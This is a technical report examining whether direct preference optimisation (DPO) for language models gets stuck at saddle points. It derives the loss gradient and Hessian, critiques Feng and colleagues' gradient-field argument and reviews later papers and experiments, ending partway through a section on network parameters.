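# Saddle points and stalled training in preference-based language model fine-tuning

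## Preference training and the ways its gradient can vanish

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does this with one loss function and no reinforcement learning. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with it, alone or in combination with other methods, but judges that it produces a solid model rather than the best one.

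Each training step follows the gradient of the loss (the vector of its slopes with respect to the parameters), so training tends to slow down wherever that gradient is small. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) argued that DPO may struggle to escape saddle points when the model already gives both answers a high probability. Assessing that argument requires the exact form of DPO's gradient and a definition of a saddle point strict enough to distinguish it from an ordinary flat region.

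### How a model scores a whole answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learn" and "-ing", in an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. At each position in a text the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens so far:

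π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give an answer with probability 0.36. Two hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Because the product gets so small, training code uses its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

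Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. For the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with good answers written by experts or by a stronger model, and the optimiser raises the log-probability of those answers. The SFT data contains no examples of answers to avoid.

Each preference pair contrasts a preferred response with a dispreferred one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline, while the dispreferred one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The usual notation is y_w for the preferred response (it "wins") and y_l for the dispreferred one (it "loses"). Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unintentional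 Unalignment* that the two responses can come from the model in training or from an existing dataset, and that the annotator can be a person or another AI system.

DPO also needs a fixed point of comparison, called the reference model, π_ref. It is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training starts, usually taken after SFT.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs. The language model then generates new answers, and training reinforces those that score well while penalizing drift from the reference model. DPO trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers.

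### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO measures progress on a pair by the margin Δ, the amount by which the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown since the reference model:

Δ = [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ stands for the trainable parameters, π_θ for the model in training, and log for the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β multiplies the margin and, according to Feng and colleagues, usually lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

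The logistic form comes from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which an annotator prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where r is the reward of a response. Lambert derives the rest as follows. If a policy maximises reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model, its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving βΔ. The DPO loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the annotator's choice, with the language model serving as the reward model.

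The gradient follows from the chain rule. Write u = βΔ. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ′(u)/σ(u), and since σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), this equals −(1 − σ(u)), or −σ(−u). The reference model does not depend on θ, so its terms drop out of the derivative of u, which leaves β(∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)). Multiplying the two parts gives

∇L = −β · s · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)), with s = σ(−βΔ)

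The optimiser steps against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The loss weight s sets the strength of this push, and it is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly relative to the reference model and small once the margin is wide.

At the first step the trained model and the reference model are the same, so Δ = 0 for every pair. The loss is then −log(1/2) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and s = 1/2. These values hold whether the model gives the two responses high or low probabilities, because the reference terms cancel them. With β = 0.1, s falls to 0.27 when Δ = 10 and to 0.007 when Δ = 50.

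Training can produce results that developers don't want even when the gradient does not vanish. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the dispreferred one falls faster. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers and saw this in every run. In one setting with Llama-3-8B, the probability of the preferred answer "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 when the dispreferred answer was "No". Training here moves the model in the wrong direction, whereas in a stall it stops making useful progress.

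### Critical points, saddle points and plateaus

A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is exactly zero. The gradient is zero at both the bottom of a valley and the top of a hill, so telling them apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive at a critical point, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum.

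The function f(a, b) = a² − b² shows the other case. Its gradient is (2a, −2b), which is zero only at the origin. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the function curves upwards along a and downwards along b. The origin is therefore a saddle point, a critical point from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction of negative curvature, along which descent can leave the saddle. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, call a critical point with at least one negative eigenvalue a strict saddle. Some saddle points are not strict. At the origin of a³ − 3ab², every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian does not identify a direction of descent.

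Game-theoretic alignment methods, such as those in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), seek the equilibrium of a two-player game. That equilibrium is also called a "saddle point", but in a different sense from the one used in this report.

Gradient descent moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of the negative gradient. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, work through a² − b² with a step size of 1/4. Each step then halves a and multiplies b by 3/2. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.001, the run goes like this:

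| Step | a | b | f(a, b) | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.017 | −0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.058 | −0.003 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.438 | −0.192 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 0.000004 | 1.478 | −2.184 | 2.96 |

Between steps 5 and 10 the function hardly changes, and someone watching only the loss curve could easily conclude that training had finished. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes the same illusion in neural networks. According to the paper, gradient descent near a saddle point moves in the right direction but takes steps that are too small, because the step length along each direction is proportional to the curvature and to the distance already covered in that direction.

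The wait grows only slowly as the starting point moves closer to the line b = 0. Starting at b = 0.000001, a thousand times closer, adds 17 steps before b passes 1. Weak curvature can lengthen the wait far more. *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) gives the general scaling as (1/δ) · ln(1/ε), where ε is the starting distance and δ reflects the strength of the curvature, so a tenth of the curvature means roughly ten times the wait.

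Each step multiplies b by 3/2, so gradient descent stays trapped only if b starts at exactly zero. Even then, a tiny push off the line is enough to escape, because later steps enlarge it by the same factor. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that gradient descent with a small enough step size and a random starting point has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. Their theorem puts no limit on how long the escape takes. Du and colleagues constructed functions with a long series of saddle points on which plain gradient descent needs exponentially many steps, while a version with occasional random pushes needs only polynomially many.

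A plateau is a region where the gradient is small but not zero. Saddle points often have plateaus around them, as the middle rows of the table show, but plateaus can also occur without saddle points. For example, the function e^(−a) has no critical point, but its slope at a = 10 is only about −0.00005. Gradient descent is slow there too, and a push doesn't help because there is no hidden downhill direction.

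### Two factors in one pair, and cancellation between pairs

In DPO, the gradient for a single pair is, up to sign, the product of a fixed positive number β, a weight s, and the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. A wide margin can make s, and with it the pair's gradient, arbitrarily small, which creates a plateau. But s never reaches zero at a finite margin, so an exact critical point for one pair requires ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) = ∇log π_θ(y_l | x). The expected reward that RLHF maximises has a gradient of a different form.

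The gradients of two responses can easily coincide in part. If the responses are identical up to their last token, the earlier factors in the two products are the same, so their gradients cancel exactly and the whole training signal comes from the final token. Feng and colleagues make the looser observation that the gradients of similarly worded responses partly counteract each other. *P²-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to answers about images, turns this into a criterion for choosing data. By this criterion, a preference pair is useful to the extent that it makes the gradient difference large in the part of the model that the training is meant to change.

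Training averages the gradient over a batch of pairs, so the average can be zero even when the gradient of each pair is not. Suppose two annotators disagree about the same two responses, so that the batch contains the pair once in each order. At the first step both weights are 1/2, and the two gradients are substantial but exactly opposite, so they cancel. The average loss of the two pairs is lowest at Δ = 0, so the optimiser is already at a minimum for that batch, not a saddle point. If three out of four annotators prefer the same response, the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 3/4, which for β = 0.1 means a margin of about 11, and the gradients cancel there too. Pairs from unrelated prompts can also cancel, because they share the same parameters and their gradients may point in opposite directions.

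Any of these causes can produce a low gradient reading during training. Checking the weight s takes little extra computation because the training code already computes the log-probabilities it depends on. An engineer has to compute each pair's gradient separately to tell whether the gradients of the two responses coincide within pairs or the gradients of different pairs cancel.

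## The argument that two likely responses stall training

In an April 2024 paper, Feng and colleagues tried to explain two problems that other researchers had reported with DPO. Models trained with it learn to avoid dispreferred responses more readily than they learn to produce preferred ones, and the results depend heavily on the quality of the preceding SFT. Feng and colleagues attribute both problems to the shape of the loss. They treat the loss for one pair as a surface over two variables, one per response, and draw the gradient as arrows. The saddle-point claim is a remark about one corner of that drawing.

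### The loss as a function of two ratios

The variable x₁ is the preferred response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The margin is then Δ = log x₁ − log x₂, which turns the DPO loss into

L = −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

This equals log(x₁^β + x₂^β) − β log x₁, and differentiating it gives the two slopes:

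∂L/∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / ( x₁ (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are −βs/x₁ and βs/x₂, where s = x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) is the loss weight. The first is negative and the second positive, so descent raises x₁ and lowers x₂. The size of the first divided by the size of the second is x₂/x₁, because β and s cancel.

That ratio is the paper's main result. It equals e^(−Δ), so it is 1 at the start of training and drops below 1 once a pair has a positive margin. At a margin of 2, the loss is about seven times as steep in x₂ as in x₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. They state that the ratio is below 1 for any pair, but in their reasoning they assume that training has already raised x₁ and lowered x₂.

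### Reading the gradient field

They set both reference probabilities to 1 in the drawing, reasoning that these constants would only stretch or compress it. This is roughly true of the slopes, but setting the constants to 1 changes what a position in the drawing means. When x₁ and x₂ are ratios to the reference probabilities, both start at 1 for every pair. With the reference probabilities set to 1, they become the plain probabilities of the two responses, and different pairs can start in different places. The claim about two likely responses depends on reading x₁ and x₂ as plain probabilities.

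The slopes below follow from the formulas with β = 0.1.

| Position on the map | (x₁, x₂) | Size of slope in x₁ | Size of slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred unlikely, dispreferred likely | (0.01, 0.9) | 6.1 | 0.068 |
| Both likely | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Both fairly unlikely | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both very unlikely | (0.01, 0.01) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Preferred likely, dispreferred very unlikely | (0.9, 0.01) | 0.043 | 3.9 |

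Feng and colleagues expect gradient descent to raise x₁ rapidly and hardly change x₂ when the preferred response is unlikely and the dispreferred one is likely. This is consistent with the slope in x₁, which is 90 times the slope in x₂. But later in the paper they write that a model starting on the left side of the map, where x₁ is small, may be slow to raise the preferred response because the gradient is larger in x₂. That does not fit the upper left of the map, where the gradient is larger in x₁.

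The argument about stalled training concerns the corner where both responses are likely. Feng and colleagues write that the overall change there is "relatively minor, potentially resulting in difficulty escaping saddle points". The slopes at (0.9, 0.9) are small, a ninth of those at (0.1, 0.1). Since s is 1/2 wherever x₁ = x₂, each slope there is 0.05 divided by the probability, so a larger probability gives a smaller slope. Feng and colleagues infer the difficulty from the short arrows in this corner. They don't locate a point where the gradient is zero or compute the Hessian, so they don't establish whether the surface has a saddle point.

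When the paper returns to the same corner to discuss SFT, it attributes slow convergence and "challenges in escaping local minima" to the small gradients there. A saddle point is not a local minimum, so applying both terms to one region suggests that the paper uses neither strictly.

A real model also can't reach this corner. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so two different responses cannot both have probability 0.9. Two equally likely responses can have a probability of at most 0.5 each, where the slopes are 0.1.

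Where the dispreferred response is very unlikely, gradient descent pushes x₂ further towards zero and changes x₁ only slightly. Feng and colleagues note that this can happen at any stage of training, whereas the two upper corners occur mainly at the beginning. At (0.9, 0.01) the slope in x₁ is 0.043, even smaller than in the corner where both responses are likely. On this map, the preferred response therefore gets a weak push whenever it is already likely, regardless of how likely the dispreferred one is.

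They describe the whole lower strip of the map the same way, including the part where both responses are unlikely. The formulas don't support that. At (0.01, 0.01) the two slopes are equal and large, and an imbalance appears only once x₂ falls below x₁.

The paper uses the map to explain why DPO depends on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT determines where on the surface a model starts, and the size and direction of the gradient vary across the surface. The paper identifies two bad starting points that poor SFT can produce. In the lower left, the model assigns both responses low probability, and the gradient does not prioritize the preferred response. In the upper right, the model assigns both high probability, and the small gradients may keep it from learning the preference data adequately. The paper presents this explanation as conditional, reports no experiments, and leaves validation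 to future work.

### What later papers kept

The part of the analysis that later papers took up was the imbalance between the two slopes. Two months later, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, derived the same slopes and ratio and added the limiting case. As the dispreferred response's probability goes to zero, its slope grows without bound (for β below 1) and the preferred response's slope vanishes. They wrote that Feng and colleagues held similar views on the gradients but offered limited analysis and no validation on real language models. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, took the formulas from Yan and colleagues and did not cite Feng and colleagues. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) again maps the loss over the two probabilities and shows that it is lowest where the dispreferred response's probability is close to zero, however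 likely the preferred response is.

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a similar point in *InfoPO* about the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. They argued that the dispreferred response's contribution becomes extremely large as its probability π nears zero, because the formula divides ∇π by π. But ∇π also shrinks as π does, and the quotient is ∇log π, which is not necessarily large when π is small. An appendix by Yan and colleagues supports this objection, since they found that the gradients from the two responses have the same scale for the logits of single tokens.

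This exposes a gap in the original map. The optimiser moves the parameters, not x₁ and x₂ themselves. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, objected that the gradient-field analysis does not directly quantify how the probabilities change, and worked out the change for one step of gradient descent. For the preferred response it is, for a small step,

change in π_θ(y_w | x) = η · β · s · π_θ(y_w | x) · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l )

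where η is the step size and g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The response's own probability multiplies the change here, whereas on the map it divides the slope. With everything else equal, a response with probability 0.9 would move nine times as far in one step as a response with probability 0.1, which is the reverse of what the short arrows suggest. In a real network everything else is rarely equal, because g_w and g_l also depend on how likely the responses are. Short arrows on the map are therefore weak evidence that training will be slow.

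Jian and colleagues agree that DPO is sensitive to its starting point. When they trained the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell. The bracketed term in the formula turned from positive to negative during the same run, so the decline came from the overlap between the two gradients growing relative to the size of g_w.

### Starting with both responses likely

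Yan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of the upper-right corner, although they designed it to find out whether DPO works better on responses that the model generated itself ("on-policy") than on responses from elsewhere. A model tends to assign higher probability to its own responses, so their four conditions roughly match the four corners of the map.

The first experiment used a toy model, a three-layer network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Likely responses started at a probability of 0.12 and unlikely ones at 0.02. When both the preferred and dispreferred responses started out likely, the preferred ones rose and the dispreferred ones fell early in training, and the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6. The preferred responses declined later, but the problems were relatively mild compared with the other three starting points. The proposed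 explanation is that a dispreferred response that starts out more likely takes longer to collapse, and that the collapse causes the damage.

They then trained two versions of the Baichuan2 language model on mathematics problems. For responses from elsewhere, they used the dataset's solutions as preferred responses and an older Qwen model's output as dispreferred ones. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5, averaged over two test sets.

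| Responses that came from Baichuan2 | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Both | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Only the dispreferred | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Only the preferred | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Neither | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Both models did best from the starting point that Feng and colleagues had identified as likely to stall training. This counts against their account as practical guidance, but it is weaker evidence against their claim about saddle points. A long solution sampled from a language model still has a minute probability, far below 0.9, and even the toy model's "likely" responses began at 0.12, where the formula with β = 0.1 gives slopes of about 0.42. The conditions also differ in who wrote the responses, so quality and style could explain part of the gap. Final test scores also can't be used to tell whether the optimiser spent time near a critical point during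 training.

Lv and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with their own starting probabilities. DPO converged smoothly when both responses started with moderate probabilities. It failed when the dispreferred response became very unlikely, and then the probabilities of both responses fell together. This failure was again in the lower part of the map.

### The saddle-point claim as a reason for a new method

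*SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the paper that takes up the saddle points. It reuses the two derivatives and the ratio, with credit, to motivate a modified DPO loss. Its summary drops the original "potentially" and states that once training enters an undesired region, DPO tends either to update the two responses unevenly or to have difficulty escaping saddle points. But the two design goals it derives from the analysis are to keep x₂ from dropping too fast and to strengthen the updates to x₁. Both address the imbalance, and neither is specific to the corner where both responses are likely.

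They also write that their experiments "confirm the capability of SGDPO to escape saddle points", based on a comparison on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat benchmark. With Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the rival methods IPO and SamPO scored almost the same, 8.04 and 8.00, but their responses averaged 383 and 289 tokens. SGDPO scored 8.14. Zhu and colleagues infer that IPO and SamPO may have become trapped in different local optima, which SGDPO avoided.

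The inference does not hold, because two methods that minimise different losses can produce responses of different lengths without either method being stuck. A local optimum is also not a saddle point. To show that training escaped a saddle point, an experimenter would need to find a near-zero gradient and a negative Hessian eigenvalue, then track the parameters as they moved away along the corresponding direction. Benchmark scores measure none of these, and a gain of 0.1 points over IPO is equally consistent with a loss that suits the benchmark better.

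## Why the simplified loss has no saddle point

Feng and colleagues expected training to get stuck near saddle points but never located any, and their own formulas show that the surface has none. For one pair, the slopes of the loss are −βs/x₁ and βs/x₂. The constant β is positive, and the loss weight s lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are positive and finite. Neither slope can then be zero, so the surface has no critical points and therefore no saddle points.

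The gradient doesn't come close to zero either. With β = 0.1 and both probabilities between 0 and 1, its minimum length is 0.071, at (1, 1). A model can only reach points where the two probabilities add up to at most 1, and there the minimum is about 0.14. The gradient also stays away from zero near the edges. As x₂ approaches zero, the slope in x₁ fades, but the slope in x₂ grows without limit.

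### Saddle-shaped everywhere

The Hessian explains why the surface can look as if it had a saddle point. Differentiating the two slopes again gives

∂²L/∂x₁² = βs(1 + β(1 − s)) / x₁²

∂²L/∂x₂² = −βs(1 − β(1 − s)) / x₂²

∂²L/∂x₁∂x₂ = −β²s(1 − s) / (x₁x₂)

The determinant of a two-by-two Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues. To compute it, multiply the first two expressions and subtract the square of the third. The terms in β(1 − s) cancel, which leaves

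det H = −β²s² / (x₁²x₂²)

The Hessian's determinant is negative at every point, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative. At (0.9, 0.9) with β = 0.1, they are about 0.065 and −0.059.

When βΔ is small, the loss is close to the simpler function log 2 − (β/2)(log x₁ − log x₂). As x₁ grows, −log x₁ falls more and more slowly, so the surface bends upwards in the x₁ direction. As x₂ grows, log x₂ rises more and more slowly, so the surface bends downwards in the x₂ direction.

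The function a² − b² also curves upward in one direction and downward in the other, but its slopes change sign at the origin and are both zero there. The slopes of the DPO loss never change sign, so from every position the loss falls as x₁ increases or x₂ decreases. Its plot curves like a saddle and has short gradient arrows in one corner, which may explain the comparison to a saddle point. But gradient descent near a true saddle point makes little progress until a tiny displacement grows, whereas in this corner it has a clear downhill direction from the first step.

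### The same loss in log-probabilities

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities only through their logarithms, so log x₁ and log x₂ are natural coordinates for it. By the chain rule, switching to these coordinates multiplies each slope by its own x, so the slopes become −βs for log x₁ and βs for log x₂.

On the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂, the loss weight is 1/2, so the slopes with respect to both log-probabilities have size β/2. For β = 0.1 that is 0.05, however likely the responses are. At the five positions compared earlier, the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ ranged from 0.043 to 6.1, while the slopes with respect to the log-probabilities range only from 0.039 to 0.061. This remaining variation comes from the loss weight.

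The small slope in the upper-right corner therefore comes from the factor 1/x. The loss depends on the proportional change in a probability, and going from 0.45 to 0.46 is an increase of about 2%, while going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it. *Rethinking DPO* attributes the dominance of the dispreferred response to the concavity of the logarithm, which is the same factor applied to x₂. When the loss is written in terms of log-probabilities, this factor disappears and the two slopes always have the same size.

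The negative curvature also disappears in these coordinates, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2β²s(1 − s) and 0. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates can't create or remove a critical point, and it can't change the signs of the eigenvalues at one. It can change those signs where the gradient is nonzero, because the Hessian there also depends on how the new coordinates curve relative to the old ones. A negative eigenvalue is therefore evidence of a saddle point only where the gradient is zero.

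*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) points to the same factor in an appendix. With probabilities as the variables, the gradient and the Hessian have no upper bound, because their formulas divide by the probability. The paper also concludes that the second derivative for the preferred response can be negative, but only because the derivation mistakenly replaces 1 − σ(βΔ) with σ(βΔ) partway through. The correct expression, the first of the three above, is always positive, and the negative curvature comes from the dispreferred response.

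### Three meanings of "likely"

"Both responses are likely" can mean that each response has a high probability as a whole, a high probability per token, or a higher probability than under the reference model. A pair's position on the map depends heavily on which meaning is used. The slopes below again use β = 0.1.

| Pair | x₁ and x₂ stand for | Position | Size of slope in x₁ or x₂ | Size of slope in log-probability |
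|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-word answers with probability 0.45 each | Probabilities | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Two 200-token answers averaging 0.8 per token | Probabilities | (4 × 10⁻²⁰, 4 × 10⁻²⁰) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05 |
| Any pair at the start of DPO | Ratios to the reference | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both responses ten times as probable as under the reference | Ratios to the reference | (10, 10) | 0.005 | 0.05 |

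Only very short answers, or answers that the model has almost memorised, can have a high overall probability. Even at 0.99 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of only 0.13. An ordinary long answer with fairly high per-token probabilities therefore falls in the extreme lower left of the map, where the formula gives a slope of about 10¹⁸. No such slope appears in training, because the optimiser doesn't adjust x₁ and x₂.

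When x₁ and x₂ are defined as ratios, they start at 1 for every pair, so their starting values don't depend on how likely the responses were after supervised fine-tuning. Both ratios can become large only if training makes both responses more probable, so the corner where both ratios are large can't be the bad starting point that Feng and colleagues describe.

The simplified loss sets the reference probabilities to 1, which simulates training without a reference model. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) mentions two methods that train this way, CPO and SimPO. Without the reference terms, s no longer has to start at 1/2. With β = 0.1, s starts at 0.98 if the preferred response starts 40 units of log-probability below the dispreferred one, and at 0.02 if it starts 40 units above. This can significantly change the early gradient.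 But two equally probable responses still give s = 1/2, whether both are likely or both unlikely.

The two methods also change the loss in other ways. SimPO normalises for length, so the probability per token matters more than the probability of the whole response. CPO adds an imitation term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, though its effect weakens as the response becomes likely, because there is less probability left to gain.

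### One adjustable logit per response

The simplest trainable model is tabular, with a separate logit for each possible response to a prompt. The table compares two such models, each with three possible responses. The entries in brackets are the derivatives with respect to the logits of the preferred, dispreferred and third responses.

| | Both likely | Both unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
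| Gradient of log π(y_w) | (0.5, −0.4, −0.1) | (0.99, −0.01, −0.98) |
| Gradient of log π(y_l) | (−0.5, 0.6, −0.1) | (−0.01, 0.99, −0.98) |
| Difference | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The gradient of each response's log-probability depends on how likely the responses are, but the difference between the two gradients does not. A response's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels this term and leaves only the difference between the logits. DPO's gradient is the difference between the two log-probability gradients multiplied by −βs, and this factor has the same size for both models at the start of training.

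Under the one-step formula from Jian and colleagues, the preferred response gains probability faster in the likely pair than in the unlikely one, at rates proportional to 0.45 and 0.01 respectively.

The loss is also convex in the logits, so along any straight line it bends upwards or runs straight. A convex function has no saddle points, because every critical point is a global minimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proved convexity for DPO with a set of responses, any two of which annotators may compare. The loss is strictly convex except in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At the minimum, each response's average win rate in the data equals the model's predicted average.

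The simplified loss is at a minimum when gradients cancel across several pairs, just as it is when they cancel because two annotators disagree about one pair. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.9, and compare the three pairs equally often. No assignment of rewards fits these preferences. The loss is lowest when all three margins are zero, where each comparison has a substantial gradient but the gradients sum to zero. This tabular model would then be at its global minimum, even though an engineer would see a zero gradient and a loss stuck at 0.693.

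Convexity alone does not determine how fast training converges. Shi and colleagues analysed the speed for the same kind of model, assuming exact gradients, uniform sampling of pairs, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that starts at the reference. With a suitable step size, the difference between βΔ and the true reward gap is at most 0.588^T after T steps for every pair, which is below 0.005 after ten steps. The bound does not depend on the number of responses or their starting probabilities.

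This result relies on a step size that scales as 1/β², which is 100 for β = 0.1. The loss is shallow when β is small, so a step size that doesn't compensate will make training slow for all pairs, whether they are likely or unlikely.

### When the minimum lies at infinity

The minimum is finite only if annotators disagree enough. When every comparison can go either way, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a finite margin fits the data best. Chen and colleagues also state their result for preference probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, but a response that always wins has no finite best logit.

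Most preference data is one-sided in this way because it contains only one or a few judgements for each pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed a dataset in which each response has its own parameter and appears in at most one pair. For any positive β, the loss approaches its lowest value only as every margin goes to infinity. Similarly, according to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), the logistic loss in ordinary classification has no finite minimiser when a model can classify every example correctly, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

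In this setting the loss has no critical point, only a plateau where the margins are wide. Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the optimiser's approach to the limit but can't change the limit itself. The limit is not necessarily a good model, because nearly all the probability can end up on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

### Log-linear policies

In a tabular model, changing one response's logit doesn't affect the others. A log-linear policy is closer to a neural network because its responses share parameters. Each response's logit is a weighted sum θ · ψ(x, y) of its fixed numerical features ψ(x, y). The normalising term cancels again, so the log-probability gap is θ · (ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)), which is linear in the parameters. Nika and colleagues point out that DPO is then equivalent to logistic regression, with each preference pair as one data point and the reference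 model supplying a constant. Its loss is convex, so sharing parameters in this way creates no saddle points.

They used the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition to show how fast gradient descent converges. A function f with lowest value f* satisfies this condition if, for some positive constant μ,

½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − f*)

at every point. Wherever the gradient is zero, the left side is zero and f must equal f*, so every critical point is a global minimum. As Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, explain, the condition also guarantees steady progress. If the curvature is at most C, a gradient step of size 1/C lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2C). By the inequality, this is at least a fraction μ/C of the remaining distance to f*. The function doesn't have to be convex. One of their examples is x² + 3 sin²(x),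 which has bumps but no false minimum.

For DPO with log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues state that the error after t steps is at most of the order of (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t, where n is the number of pairs. The error here is the squared difference between a pair's current log-probability gap and its final one, averaged over the training pairs. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The sets of prompts and responses are finite, and no feature vector is longer than 1.
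- The true reward is a linear function of known features, and a log-linear policy can represent the best regularised policy.
- The two responses in every pair have different features.
- The parameters stay inside a ball of fixed radius B. After any step that leaves the ball, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point in it.

The ball is essential because a positive μ exists for any bounded set of margins, but no single μ works for all margins. For a single pair, with f as a function of βΔ, the ratio of ½‖∇f‖² to f − f* falls from 0.18 at βΔ = 0 to 0.003 at βΔ = 5, and it keeps falling towards zero. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so the best point in the ball lies on its boundary, which ordinary DPO training does not have. The gradient at that point is not zero.

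Exponential convergence can also be slow. Without the omitted constants, the formula gives about 69,000 full gradient steps to halve the error when β = 0.1 and there are 10,000 pairs. Those constants make the guarantee exponentially weaker as the ball grows.

Convexity alone rules out saddle points, but the precise rate is less certain. Its proof bounds the total gradient from below by adding up the squared gradients of the separate pairs, which is wrong when those gradients cancel. The constants in the appendix also imply a different dependence on β from the stated one. The PL condition doesn't depend on that proof, because Karimi and colleagues show that logistic regression satisfies it on any closed and bounded set.

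### From logits to network parameters

A language model has logits for tokens rather than whole responses, but this alone can't produce a saddle point. If an optimiser could freely set the token logits after every possible beginning of a response, up to some maximum length, it would in effect be choosing the probability of every complete response. The token logits would then be another set of coordinates for the tabular model, and a change of coordinates creates no critical points.

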